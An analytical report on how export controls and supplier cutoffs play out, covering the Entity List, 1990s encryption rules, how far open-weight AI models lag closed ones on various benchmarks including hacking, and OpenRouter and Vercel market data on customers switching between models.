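The US Commerce Department maintains several lists of foreign organisations that American firms may supply only under special conditions. The best known, the Entity List, includes the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. A firm needs a licence to sell controlled items to anyone on it, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

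*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) traced the business relationships of listed Chinese firms and their American suppliers. The listed firms lost American suppliers but found new Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already sold to the listed firms then earned more revenue. The most prominent example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips. Chinese firms bought its machines for years before the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted their export.

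American suppliers cut off more customers than the rules required. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), which summarises the same research, reports that affected suppliers ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers, including unlisted ones, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new relationships. Some may have feared liability if an unlisted customer passed goods on to a listed one. An AI company with similar fears might refuse every customer in a country when the government had named only a few, and so push many harmless users towards open-weight models.

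The suppliers didn't find new customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their shares fell about 2.5% after an announcement, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue fell 8.6%.

Keeping the same number of suppliers doesn't mean that a Chinese firm replaced what it had lost. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to estimate that being added to the Entity List cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%. The firms' solvency did not change significantly, so on average the controls shrank them without forcing them out of business. The estimates may overstate the losses, because the data don't show whether a listed firm had moved work to a new, related company. Even so, such a large fall in revenue suggests that listed firms did not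 simply switch suppliers and carry on.

#### Research spending and patents

Controls can also encourage the development of substitutes. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule that restricted American exports to China of goods useful to its military. The Commerce Department's draft covered 77 product categories, but it dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu and colleagues could therefore compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

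Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. The affected firms raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%. Chinese companies that had supplied these firms with controlled goods before 2007 more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found a similar division after more recent sanctions, in which the targeted firms and their customers suffered while companies further up the supply chain became more productive and more inventive.

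Patents are evidence of effort and some success, but not that a Chinese part worked as well as the American one. Imports may have stayed low because Chinese firms were making the goods at home or because they were doing without. Still, the two groups of findings are compatible. A control hurts the firm that loses its supplier, but it gives potential replacement suppliers customers and a reason to invest. If the same happens in AI, a cutoff will hurt the excluded users for a while and help the developers of open-weight models for longer.

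### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Key length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the US State Department treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions until 1996, under the same rules as weapons. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all.

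In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export products with keys of up to 56 bits, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. In return, they had to submit plans to develop products with "key recovery", which lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. This would have kept messages accessible to the police and intelligence agencies. The government was using access to foreign markets to get a concession from its own software industry.

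The policy was based on the assumption that foreign buyers who couldn't get strong American encryption would have to accept something weaker. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products developed in 35 countries outside the United States, and more countries were starting to produce them. The count doesn't show how many people used the products, or how many would have existed without the American controls. But it does show that foreign buyers had plenty of other sellers to choose from, while the controls put American companies at a disadvantage in competing with them.

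The administration announced a major relaxation of encryption export controls on 16 September 1999, three months after Hoffman and colleagues published their survey, and issued the new rules in January 2000. The survey was one of several pressures. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes bills then before both houses of Congress and court cases in which plaintiffs argued that the controls violated their right to free speech. Governments that coordinate their export controls had also agreed in December 1998 to simplify the rules on many encryption products. The Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* presents the new policy as evolving with the market for security products.

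The government stopped trying to keep strong encryption from private users worldwide and concentrated on collecting information and controlling sales to a few important buyers. Companies still had to submit products for review before selling them, report exports afterwards, and get a licence to sell strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and "nations of concern".

In 2016 the argument resumed in a different form, when American and British officials wanted companies to build in "backdoors" that would let the authorities read encrypted data. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 survey with help from readers of Schneier's security blog. They found 865 products in 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States, and they regard these totals as lower bounds. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34%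 were open source, meaning that anyone could read and copy the code. The survey found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products. Advertised strength is weaker evidence than testing, but many products in both groups used the same published algorithms.

Very few of the products from 1999 were still around, but foreign encryption remained available because people kept writing new programs. Some projects could also move to another country or continue without their original developers. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a popular disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, and groups in France, Germany and Tanzania built on its code. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year.

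Schneier and colleagues concluded that a law requiring encryption backdoors would catch careless criminals but not the capable ones it was meant for, who could easily switch to a foreign product. They also concluded that most of the burden would fall on people who didn't care enough to switch. The researchers may underrate the value of catching careless criminals, who may well be numerous. Their reasoning suggests that a use restriction in the most popular closed AI models could affect many casual users but do little to stop a determined one.

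### The foreign availability test

US export law has a test, called foreign availability, for whether substitutes have made a control useless. The test is met when buyers can get comparable items from other countries in sufficient quantity and quality. The control then mostly reduces American companies' sales, which is a reason to drop it.

The foreign availability test has rarely ended a control. When President Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, his executive order exempted it from the foreign availability provisions, even though it had looked like an ideal candidate for the test. Availability also counted for little in the review of the 2007 China rule. Liu and colleagues rank availability from other countries last of three criteria, after the item's military use and the extent of American exports. The review removed 18 of the 77 categories, but this ranking suggests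 that availability alone was seldom the reason.

Officials have some reason to be cautious about assuming that foreign substitutes will defeat a control. After the 2007 rule, Chinese firms' imports of the controlled goods from all foreign sources fell by more than half, although critics had predicted that China would buy the goods elsewhere or make them itself. Foreign suppliers may sell a comparable product but not in the amounts a country needs. A government can also persuade a foreign supplier's government to join the control, as Washington eventually did with the Dutch government over ASML.

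Open-weight models would easily pass the quantity part of such a test, because anyone can copy the weights and only the chips needed to run them could be in short supply. Quality would be harder to judge because it depends on the task, so officials would have to assess it separately for each use. Persuading a foreign government to join the controls also works less well, because it can block future releases but can't recall weights that are already public.

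### Free copies and scarce chips

Open-weight models can be copied across borders without a trader in a neutral country or a customs check, the same feature that did most to defeat the encryption controls. What Russia paid to evade sanctions is therefore a poor guide to the price of obtaining weights. Russian buyers paid more because sellers of scarce goods could charge more, but a developer that has published its weights can't raise the price of copies that other people already have.

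An encryption program runs on an ordinary computer, but a model the size of Kimi K3 needs data-centre chips. A sanctioned ministry could download the model as easily as a foreigner in 1999 could buy encryption software, but it would then have to obtain the chips the way a Russian factory obtains its components. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that China had not replaced the sanctioning countries as a supplier to Russia in two important categories, processors and other integrated circuits. Hong Kong took over those sales, which suggests that Western-made chips were still reaching Russia indirectly. The Russian record is a fair guide to what happens when chips are restricted. Buyers with enough money and determination get some, usually later and at a higher price, and ordinary firms may get too few.

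The supply of new models is also more fragile than the supply of new encryption programs. Cryptography is taught all over the world, and a small team can write a good encryption program with published algorithms. Training a model near the frontier takes so much computing power that few organisations can afford it. The groups that took over TrueCrypt could maintain it with the code alone. People who hold the weights of an abandoned model can keep using and adapting it, but most couldn't train a successor. If the main open-weight developers stopped publishing weights, users would still have a substitute, but it would fall further behind the frontier each year.

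## How close open-weight models come to closed ones

At the end of 2025, the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the capability gap between open-weight and closed models at less than a year and noted that it had shortened. Most estimates from late 2026 are well below a year. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* reports that Hugging Face, the main download site for open-weight models, puts the gap at two to five months. Raschka's measurement of 93 days falls within that range. Other estimates run from a couple of weeks to ten months, largely because people convert test scores into time differently.

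### How a test score becomes a lag

Raschka uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high, and counts the days since. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the closed model used for the comparison, Claude Fable 5.1, had been available for 64 days. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, so measuring it only on release days makes it look smaller than it usually is.

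Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations of Epoch AI's index, each based on a random resample of the benchmark results. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would raise the average to six months.

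The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its statistical model, an AI model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI can compare models that did not all take the same tests. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points above it solves ten out of eleven. CAISI then finds the American model with a similar score. In the spring, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

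In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. In this fit, the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models have horizons about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, the best open-weight model would have had one of about seven.

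The largest figures come from *How far behind are open models*, which records how long open-weight models took to reach each level of ability after closed models did. One wait of about ten months ended when Kimi K2.5 became the first open-weight model to pass an old closed-model level, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier when Moonshot released it. This waiting time is the most relevant of the measures for a user with a fixed need, but it depends heavily on which models people happened to test.

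Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, so its results show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied a look-back like Raschka's to the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered software, science, mathematics and hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covered only hacking.

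| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

All four lags compare GLM-5.2 with an older closed model, so they don't show how far it trailed the newest one. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60 on the index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51.

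### The releases of mid-2026

Kimi K3 followed in July, and analysts disagreed about whether the gap still existed. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building websites and user interfaces), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarised his view as a gap of a couple of weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the gap was six months and was certain it was at least four, because Moonshot had scored the model at maximum effort and it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Raschka's method gives a gap of 95 days.

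Fedasiuk's reading is now hard to defend. In June, the AI company Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a trend line through past lags and projected that the gap would vanish around that date. Doubleword warned that the line rested on a single benchmark. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka uses, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

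### The gap by kind of work

For much everyday work, open-weight models nearly match closed ones. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 98.6% on a set of advanced school mathematics, within a few points of every closed model tested. Part of this closeness arises because the tests are too easy to distinguish between models that all score above 90%. Including such tests in an average also makes the overall lag look smaller.

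The results were very different on PortBench, where a model rewrites a whole command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 80.1%. CAISI wrote this benchmark and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also thinks open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially for people who constantly bring them new problems.

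The gap in office work falls somewhere in between. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks with chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. A company that lost access to Fable 5 would notice the difference but could keep working with Kimi K3.

#### Hacking

UK AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities.

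UK AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 also finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. A real company would be a harder target, because the simulated network has no active defenders and was built with a way through.

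Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It did not gain full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. In August, Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which combines several hacking benchmarks, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The combined figure is the better guide to overall hacking skill, though Z.ai's result may be correct for that one test.

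These comparisons also understate what open-weight models offer an attacker, because a stronger closed model doesn't help an attacker whose requests it refuses. CAISI ran the closed models with their outer safety filters switched off to measure their maximum capability. The public gets the filtered versions, which may block requests to build exploits, whereas GLM-5.2 never refused one.

#### Biology

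No comparable estimate of the lag exists for dangerous biological work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were right. The result is some evidence about the model's safeguards, but almost none about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

#### Models that nobody outside can use

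Raschka and Epoch AI both note that closed developers may have stronger models than the ones they sell. The gap between the best closed model, released or not, and the best open-weight model is therefore probably larger than any published figure. Access to an unreleased model is the easiest to control, because the developer has no customers to cut off and nobody outside can compare a substitute with it.

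### When a cutoff stops binding

Cutting off access to closed models limits only users who need a more capable model than the best open-weight one, and only until an open-weight model reaches the level they need. If a company had lost access to every closed model on 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, its best substitute would have been about as good as Kimi K3. Closed models had reached that level on 23 April, so the company would have fallen back by a little over four months.

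Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro around 23 October. A company willing to send its data to Moonshot could then buy a model that matched Fable 5.1's overall ability, after 52 days without one. A company that needed its own copy of the model had to wait until 4 November, but after that no supplier could take the ability away again. The cutoff still put a company that needed the best model available at a disadvantage on 3 December, because Claude Fable 5.2 had surpassed the earlier models.

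An open-weight model can match a closed model's overall score without matching all of its abilities. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, so a user who wanted Fable 5.1 for hacking may have had to wait longer for an open-weight substitute.

The software firm described earlier needs better models as its competitors' tools improve. It loses little by using an open-weight model for routine coding, but a good deal on long unsupervised jobs such as porting a program. Many firms will need less. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive quoted in ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), thinks that more than 90% of people could do without Anthropic's strongest models and only need "something good enough". This is one customer's guess, though it fits the test results for everyday work.

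For some time, open-weight models have been good enough that no cutoff could stop a sanctioned ministry from using AI to translate and sort documents. For attacking other countries' networks, open-weight models are still behind closed ones, but only by months. Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones matters more than its average result for a ministry planning such attacks, because the ministry can run the model a hundred times and keep the attempt that works.

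Each kind of harm requires a certain level of model capability, so cutting off access to closed models permanently stops working once an open-weight model reaches that level. In October, for example, Epoch AI researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks that needed one click from the victim. They did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The researchers were skilled, and a novice might not have succeeded, but no American company can now prevent a skilled attacker from using a model with this ability.

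### What it takes to run a large model

An open-weight model is a substitute only if the excluded user can run it, and running Kimi K3 takes at least eight data-centre chips. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the storage each one takes. Z.ai published the 744 billion parameters of GLM-5, its February 2026 model, at 16 bits each, so Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the model's size as about 1.5 terabytes. At 8 bits each, the parameters would take about 0.74 terabytes.

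CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter on rented servers with Nvidia chips and reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests, so halving the storage seems to reduce quality very little. Kimi K3 has less room for this kind of saving because Moonshot already stores it in a compact form that works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter.

Users with less equipment can run smaller models, which trail closed models by more. On the Artificial Analysis index, Mozilla puts the best model that runs on one server ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on a single chip 23 points below. Ten points is about the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 in June. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A user who has to run everything on a desktop computer may therefore be up to a year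 behind, compared with a few months for a user who can rent a large model from a host.

In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure costs as an obstacle to using open models, and 17% named insufficient performance. Using a hosting company removes most of the infrastructure cost. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at Z.ai's prices. But a host can also cut users off, and a sanctioned ministry is the user most likely to be refused.

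### Whether the supply will last

Very few companies supply the best open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main releases since 2023. Its four entries for 2026, up to August, are GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all from Z.ai or Moonshot. Meta's Llama models appear four times in the list's first two years, but Meta offers its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba also kept some of its stronger Qwen models closed.

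Developers can delay releasing a model's weights for safety reasons as well as financial ones. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights to test the model's hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published them anyway. Later models will be better at hacking, so the next delay could be longer.

Funding may matter more. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, with the effects on their models visible three to nine months later. Stock investors have been more optimistic so far. CAISI notes that Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose about tenfold in the six months after it went public, to $65 billion. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) considers open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and thinks the phase of charging for that dependence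 has begun. A developer following that strategy would have good reason to keep its best model closed once enough customers relied on its models.

American controls also constrain Chinese developers by keeping the most advanced chips from them, and since November the controls have covered many chips rented abroad. The House committee adds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, a reference to distillation. If the committee is right, closed suppliers might slow their competitors more by detecting distillation than by cutting off ordinary users. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

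A nine-month lag would restore much of a closed supplier's power over the software firm, because the firm needs to keep up. It would not remove abilities that open-weight models already have, so the attacker with a copy of GLM-5.3 could still do everything the model allows now.

If Chinese open-weight models became unavailable, users could also turn to American ones. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. Raschka estimates that Ergo is 177 days behind the closed frontier, level with June's Claude Fable 5, so users who had to give up Chinese models would fall about three months further behind.

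## What market data show about switching between models

Test scores show which open-weight models could replace a closed one, but not whether customers would switch. Much of the public evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models through one account and one API. Developers buy credit and name a model in each request. OpenRouter passes the request to the company that made the model or to a host, and earns a fee of about 5%. It also publishes how many tokens each model processes, which most AI companies don't disclose.

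OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most firms. They do this by changing a name in the request, and those who choose a fallback model in advance might hardly notice a cutoff. A firm that buys directly from its suppliers has to connect its software to each one separately and keep track of different charges, as Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*.

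OpenRouter's customers are unusual in other ways. Many are young companies that build apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of the tokens in late 2025. The data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or a similar app directly. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market.

### Cheap models that most customers passed over

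Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of models on OpenRouter with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. They found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with equal scores, and rounded the figure to 90%. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) repeat the 90% figure in a journal version of the study that uses only OpenRouter data.

Despite the discount, open-weight models had only about 25% of tokens in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. (The introduction to the 2025 study puts the share consistently below 30%, which doesn't fit the August figure.) Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially a cheap coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. These 20-point swings within a year suggest that some developers follow the best offer and don't much care whether a model's weights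 are public.

Established firms switched models less. Demirer and colleagues also had customer records up to June 2025 from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In any month, more than half of the firms used a single model. The share using several had doubled in two years, from about 25% to about 50%, but most of these firms still put over 90% of their usage on one model, which looks more like experimenting than dividing work among models. The records probably overstate firms' loyalty, because OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, and firms could have been buying Claude or Gemini elsewhere.

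Companies that use AI models heavily now spread their work across many of them, so they have already tested replacements. The web-hosting company Vercel runs AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, for companies whose products are already in use. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Vercel customers sending 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly use one model on average, while those sending more than 10 million use 35.

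Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers bought a closed model although an open-weight one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks, and estimated how much the customers would have saved by switching. The savings came to between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Scaled up to the whole market, their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion, which assumes that customers elsewhere overlook open-weight models about as often as OpenRouter's do.

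Nagle and Yue can't tell whether the customers stayed with closed models because switching was costly, because they distrusted foreign models, or because closed models were better in ways that public benchmarks miss. CAISI's private coding test suggests that closed models do have such an advantage for some work.

The effect of a cutoff would depend on which explanation is right. Customers who stayed because of the cost of switching would pay that cost once and then have a cheaper model, whereas those who stayed for quality would go without it for as long as the cutoff lasted. The $24.8 billion could therefore reflect either weak or strong dependence on closed suppliers.

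### How customers respond to a price rise

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, from August 2025 to February 2026, to estimate how closely models compete. The measure is the cross-elasticity, the percentage change in the use of one product when the price of another rises by 1%. (It is related to the elasticity of substitution in the theory of supplier power, but the numbers are not interchangeable.)

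The posted price of a model rarely changes, which leaves little to measure. Lisk therefore combined each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, 20 in all, whose average prices do change. The demand model is "nested", meaning it puts open-weight and closed products in separate groups and allows customers to switch more readily within a group than between them.

For the ten largest products, the average cross-elasticity was 0.126 within a group and 0.008 between groups, a ratio of about 15. If the price of one closed product rose by 10%, use of every other closed product would rise by about 1.3%, and use of each open-weight product by less than 0.1%.

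Both numbers are small partly because each product has a small market share, so the customers it loses make little difference to any one competitor. Lisk's estimates imply that when a typical closed product raises its price slightly, about 84 of every 100 tokens it loses go to other closed products and only three go to open-weight ones. The other 13 leave the platform.

Lisk's division of models into open-weight and closed is an assumption. The data could have shown that this division made no difference, but they showed a large difference. Lisk did not test other divisions, such as one between cheap and expensive models. Open-weight models are mostly cheap, so the same data might have shown a strong division by price too.

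Lisk also had to assume how much demand lies outside OpenRouter, and set it at half of the total. Demand models call this the "outside option", which has a different meaning in bargaining. The ratio hardly changes if the true share is a third, but it jumps to about 52 if the share is 60%, and at two-thirds the model stops making sense. Nagle and Yue's estimate of OpenRouter's size would put the outside share above 99%. The relevant figure is probably lower, because it should cover only what OpenRouter's own customers might buy elsewhere, but nobody has measured that.

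Customers who ignore a small price difference may still be able to switch. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model and found that a host that cut its price by 1% gained about 1.1% more tokens. Because these hosts run the same weights, customers would lose little by moving to the cheapest one, apart from differences in speed and reliability, yet most evidently don't. Some of the movement that did occur was probably due to OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host for the customer.

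### Where the users of a new model come from

A new release changes which models customers can get, so it is a better guide to the effects of a cutoff than a price change. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines how use of other models on OpenRouter changed when a popular one arrived. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but there was no obvious change for GPT-4o, DeepSeek or Llama. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, in the same month. It soon overtook all the models in the comparison, and none of them lost users when it did, so it seems to have brought new work to the market.

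Demirer and colleagues found the same two patterns in later releases. Claude 4 Sonnet took most of its early use from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Grok Code Fast 1 took no immediate share from other models. The method only compares usage before and after a release, so a large app that joined OpenRouter in the same week would look like new demand.

These patterns suggest that if Anthropic had withdrawn only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of its users would have gone back to the older Claude model. Losing all Claude models would have been a much bigger change, and the data contain no event like it. Some of the new work that came with Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been worth doing only with a fast, cheap model. If Google had withdrawn that model, some of this work might have stopped.

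### The rise of open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models went on to take most of OpenRouter's tokens, and Chinese developers supplied most of the growth. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz report in *State of AI* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. By April 2026, Chinese developers had 52% of the tokens processed by the platform's leading developers, up from 15% a year earlier, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles OpenRouter's daily counts for the ten largest developers, shows open-weight models' share rising from 40% in March to 60% in mid-June.

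OpenRouter's own rankings confirm the change. In one week of late October, seven of its ten most used models came from Chinese developers, and an eighth was Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. The other two, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, are closed American models and accounted for 14% of the ten models' tokens.

Free offers inflate these totals. That week, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens and the paid version only 1.5 trillion. Dataconomy describes similar giveaways of an earlier MiniMax model. But free offers can't explain the whole lead, because without the two free models in October's top ten, the closed models' share would rise only from 14% to 17%. The compilation of daily counts also leaves out a Xiaomi model that was free for two weeks in the spring.

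The lead is smaller when measured in requests instead of tokens. In the week beginning 19 October, the companies on OpenRouter's list that are known mainly for open-weight models had about 48% of requests. Token counts favour models used for long agent tasks, which can use many tokens per request. On Vercel's service, for example, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

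Closed models can lose share of tokens without losing customers. CodeSOTA found that total tokens grew elevenfold in a year. Developers outside China therefore processed about six times as many tokens as before, even though their share fell from 85% to 48%.

Some customers did leave, however. Google's share of the tokens on Vercel's service fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Vercel reports that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. Between June and July, Google's volume fell by almost 30% while total volume grew by 59%. Vercel's customers also change models much more readily than the Azure firms of 2025 seemed to. In July, three in five of its larger customers changed at least a quarter of their model mix, which they can do by editing one line of code.

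### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Spending shifted toward open-weight models much less than token use did. Minevich (2026), a venture investor, writes in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending, so its average token cost about seven times as much as the average token from everyone else. Vercel reports a similar gap on its own service in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, while their share of spending stayed under 4%.

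| Service and date | Models | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | Open-weight | 20% | Under 5% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | Open-weight | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Open-weight | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic | 30% | 65% |
| OpenRouter, mid-2026 (Minevich) | Anthropic | 12% | About half |

Vercel works out spending from list prices, so the figures ignore discounts, and it counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight suppliers.

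The 2025 studies, which found that customers stuck with closed models, are compatible with the 2026 token counts. A software firm can spend most of its AI budget on Claude for its hardest programming and build a new customer-service agent on DeepSeek that uses most of its tokens. By token count, the firm is now mainly an open-weight user, although it has not moved any work from one model to the other. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using frontier models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

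Timing also explains some of the difference. Lisk's data end in February 2026, before open-weight models overtook closed ones and before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. Those two models account for nearly all of the July rise in open-weight spending on Vercel's service, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Customers were starting to pay substantial sums for open-weight models, presumably for work they would earlier have given to closed ones.

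That small rise in open-weight models' share of spending weakens closed suppliers' power to cut customers off. If every closed supplier withdrew at once, the multiplier in the formula for the buyer's cost would be about 5 when open-weight models have 4% of spending and about 3.4 when they have 8.6%, using the illustrative elasticity of 3.

### Why a price response doesn't predict a cutoff

A price study measures the behaviour of the customers closest to leaving, whereas a cutoff also affects customers who would never have left by choice. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for a closed model and could do the same work with an open-weight model for $10,000, but its engineers are busy and don't want to spend three months switching. If the price rises by 10%, the firm stays. If the supplier cuts it off, the firm switches and then saves $90,000 a year. A price study would show no substitution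 in this case, even though the firm has an excellent substitute.

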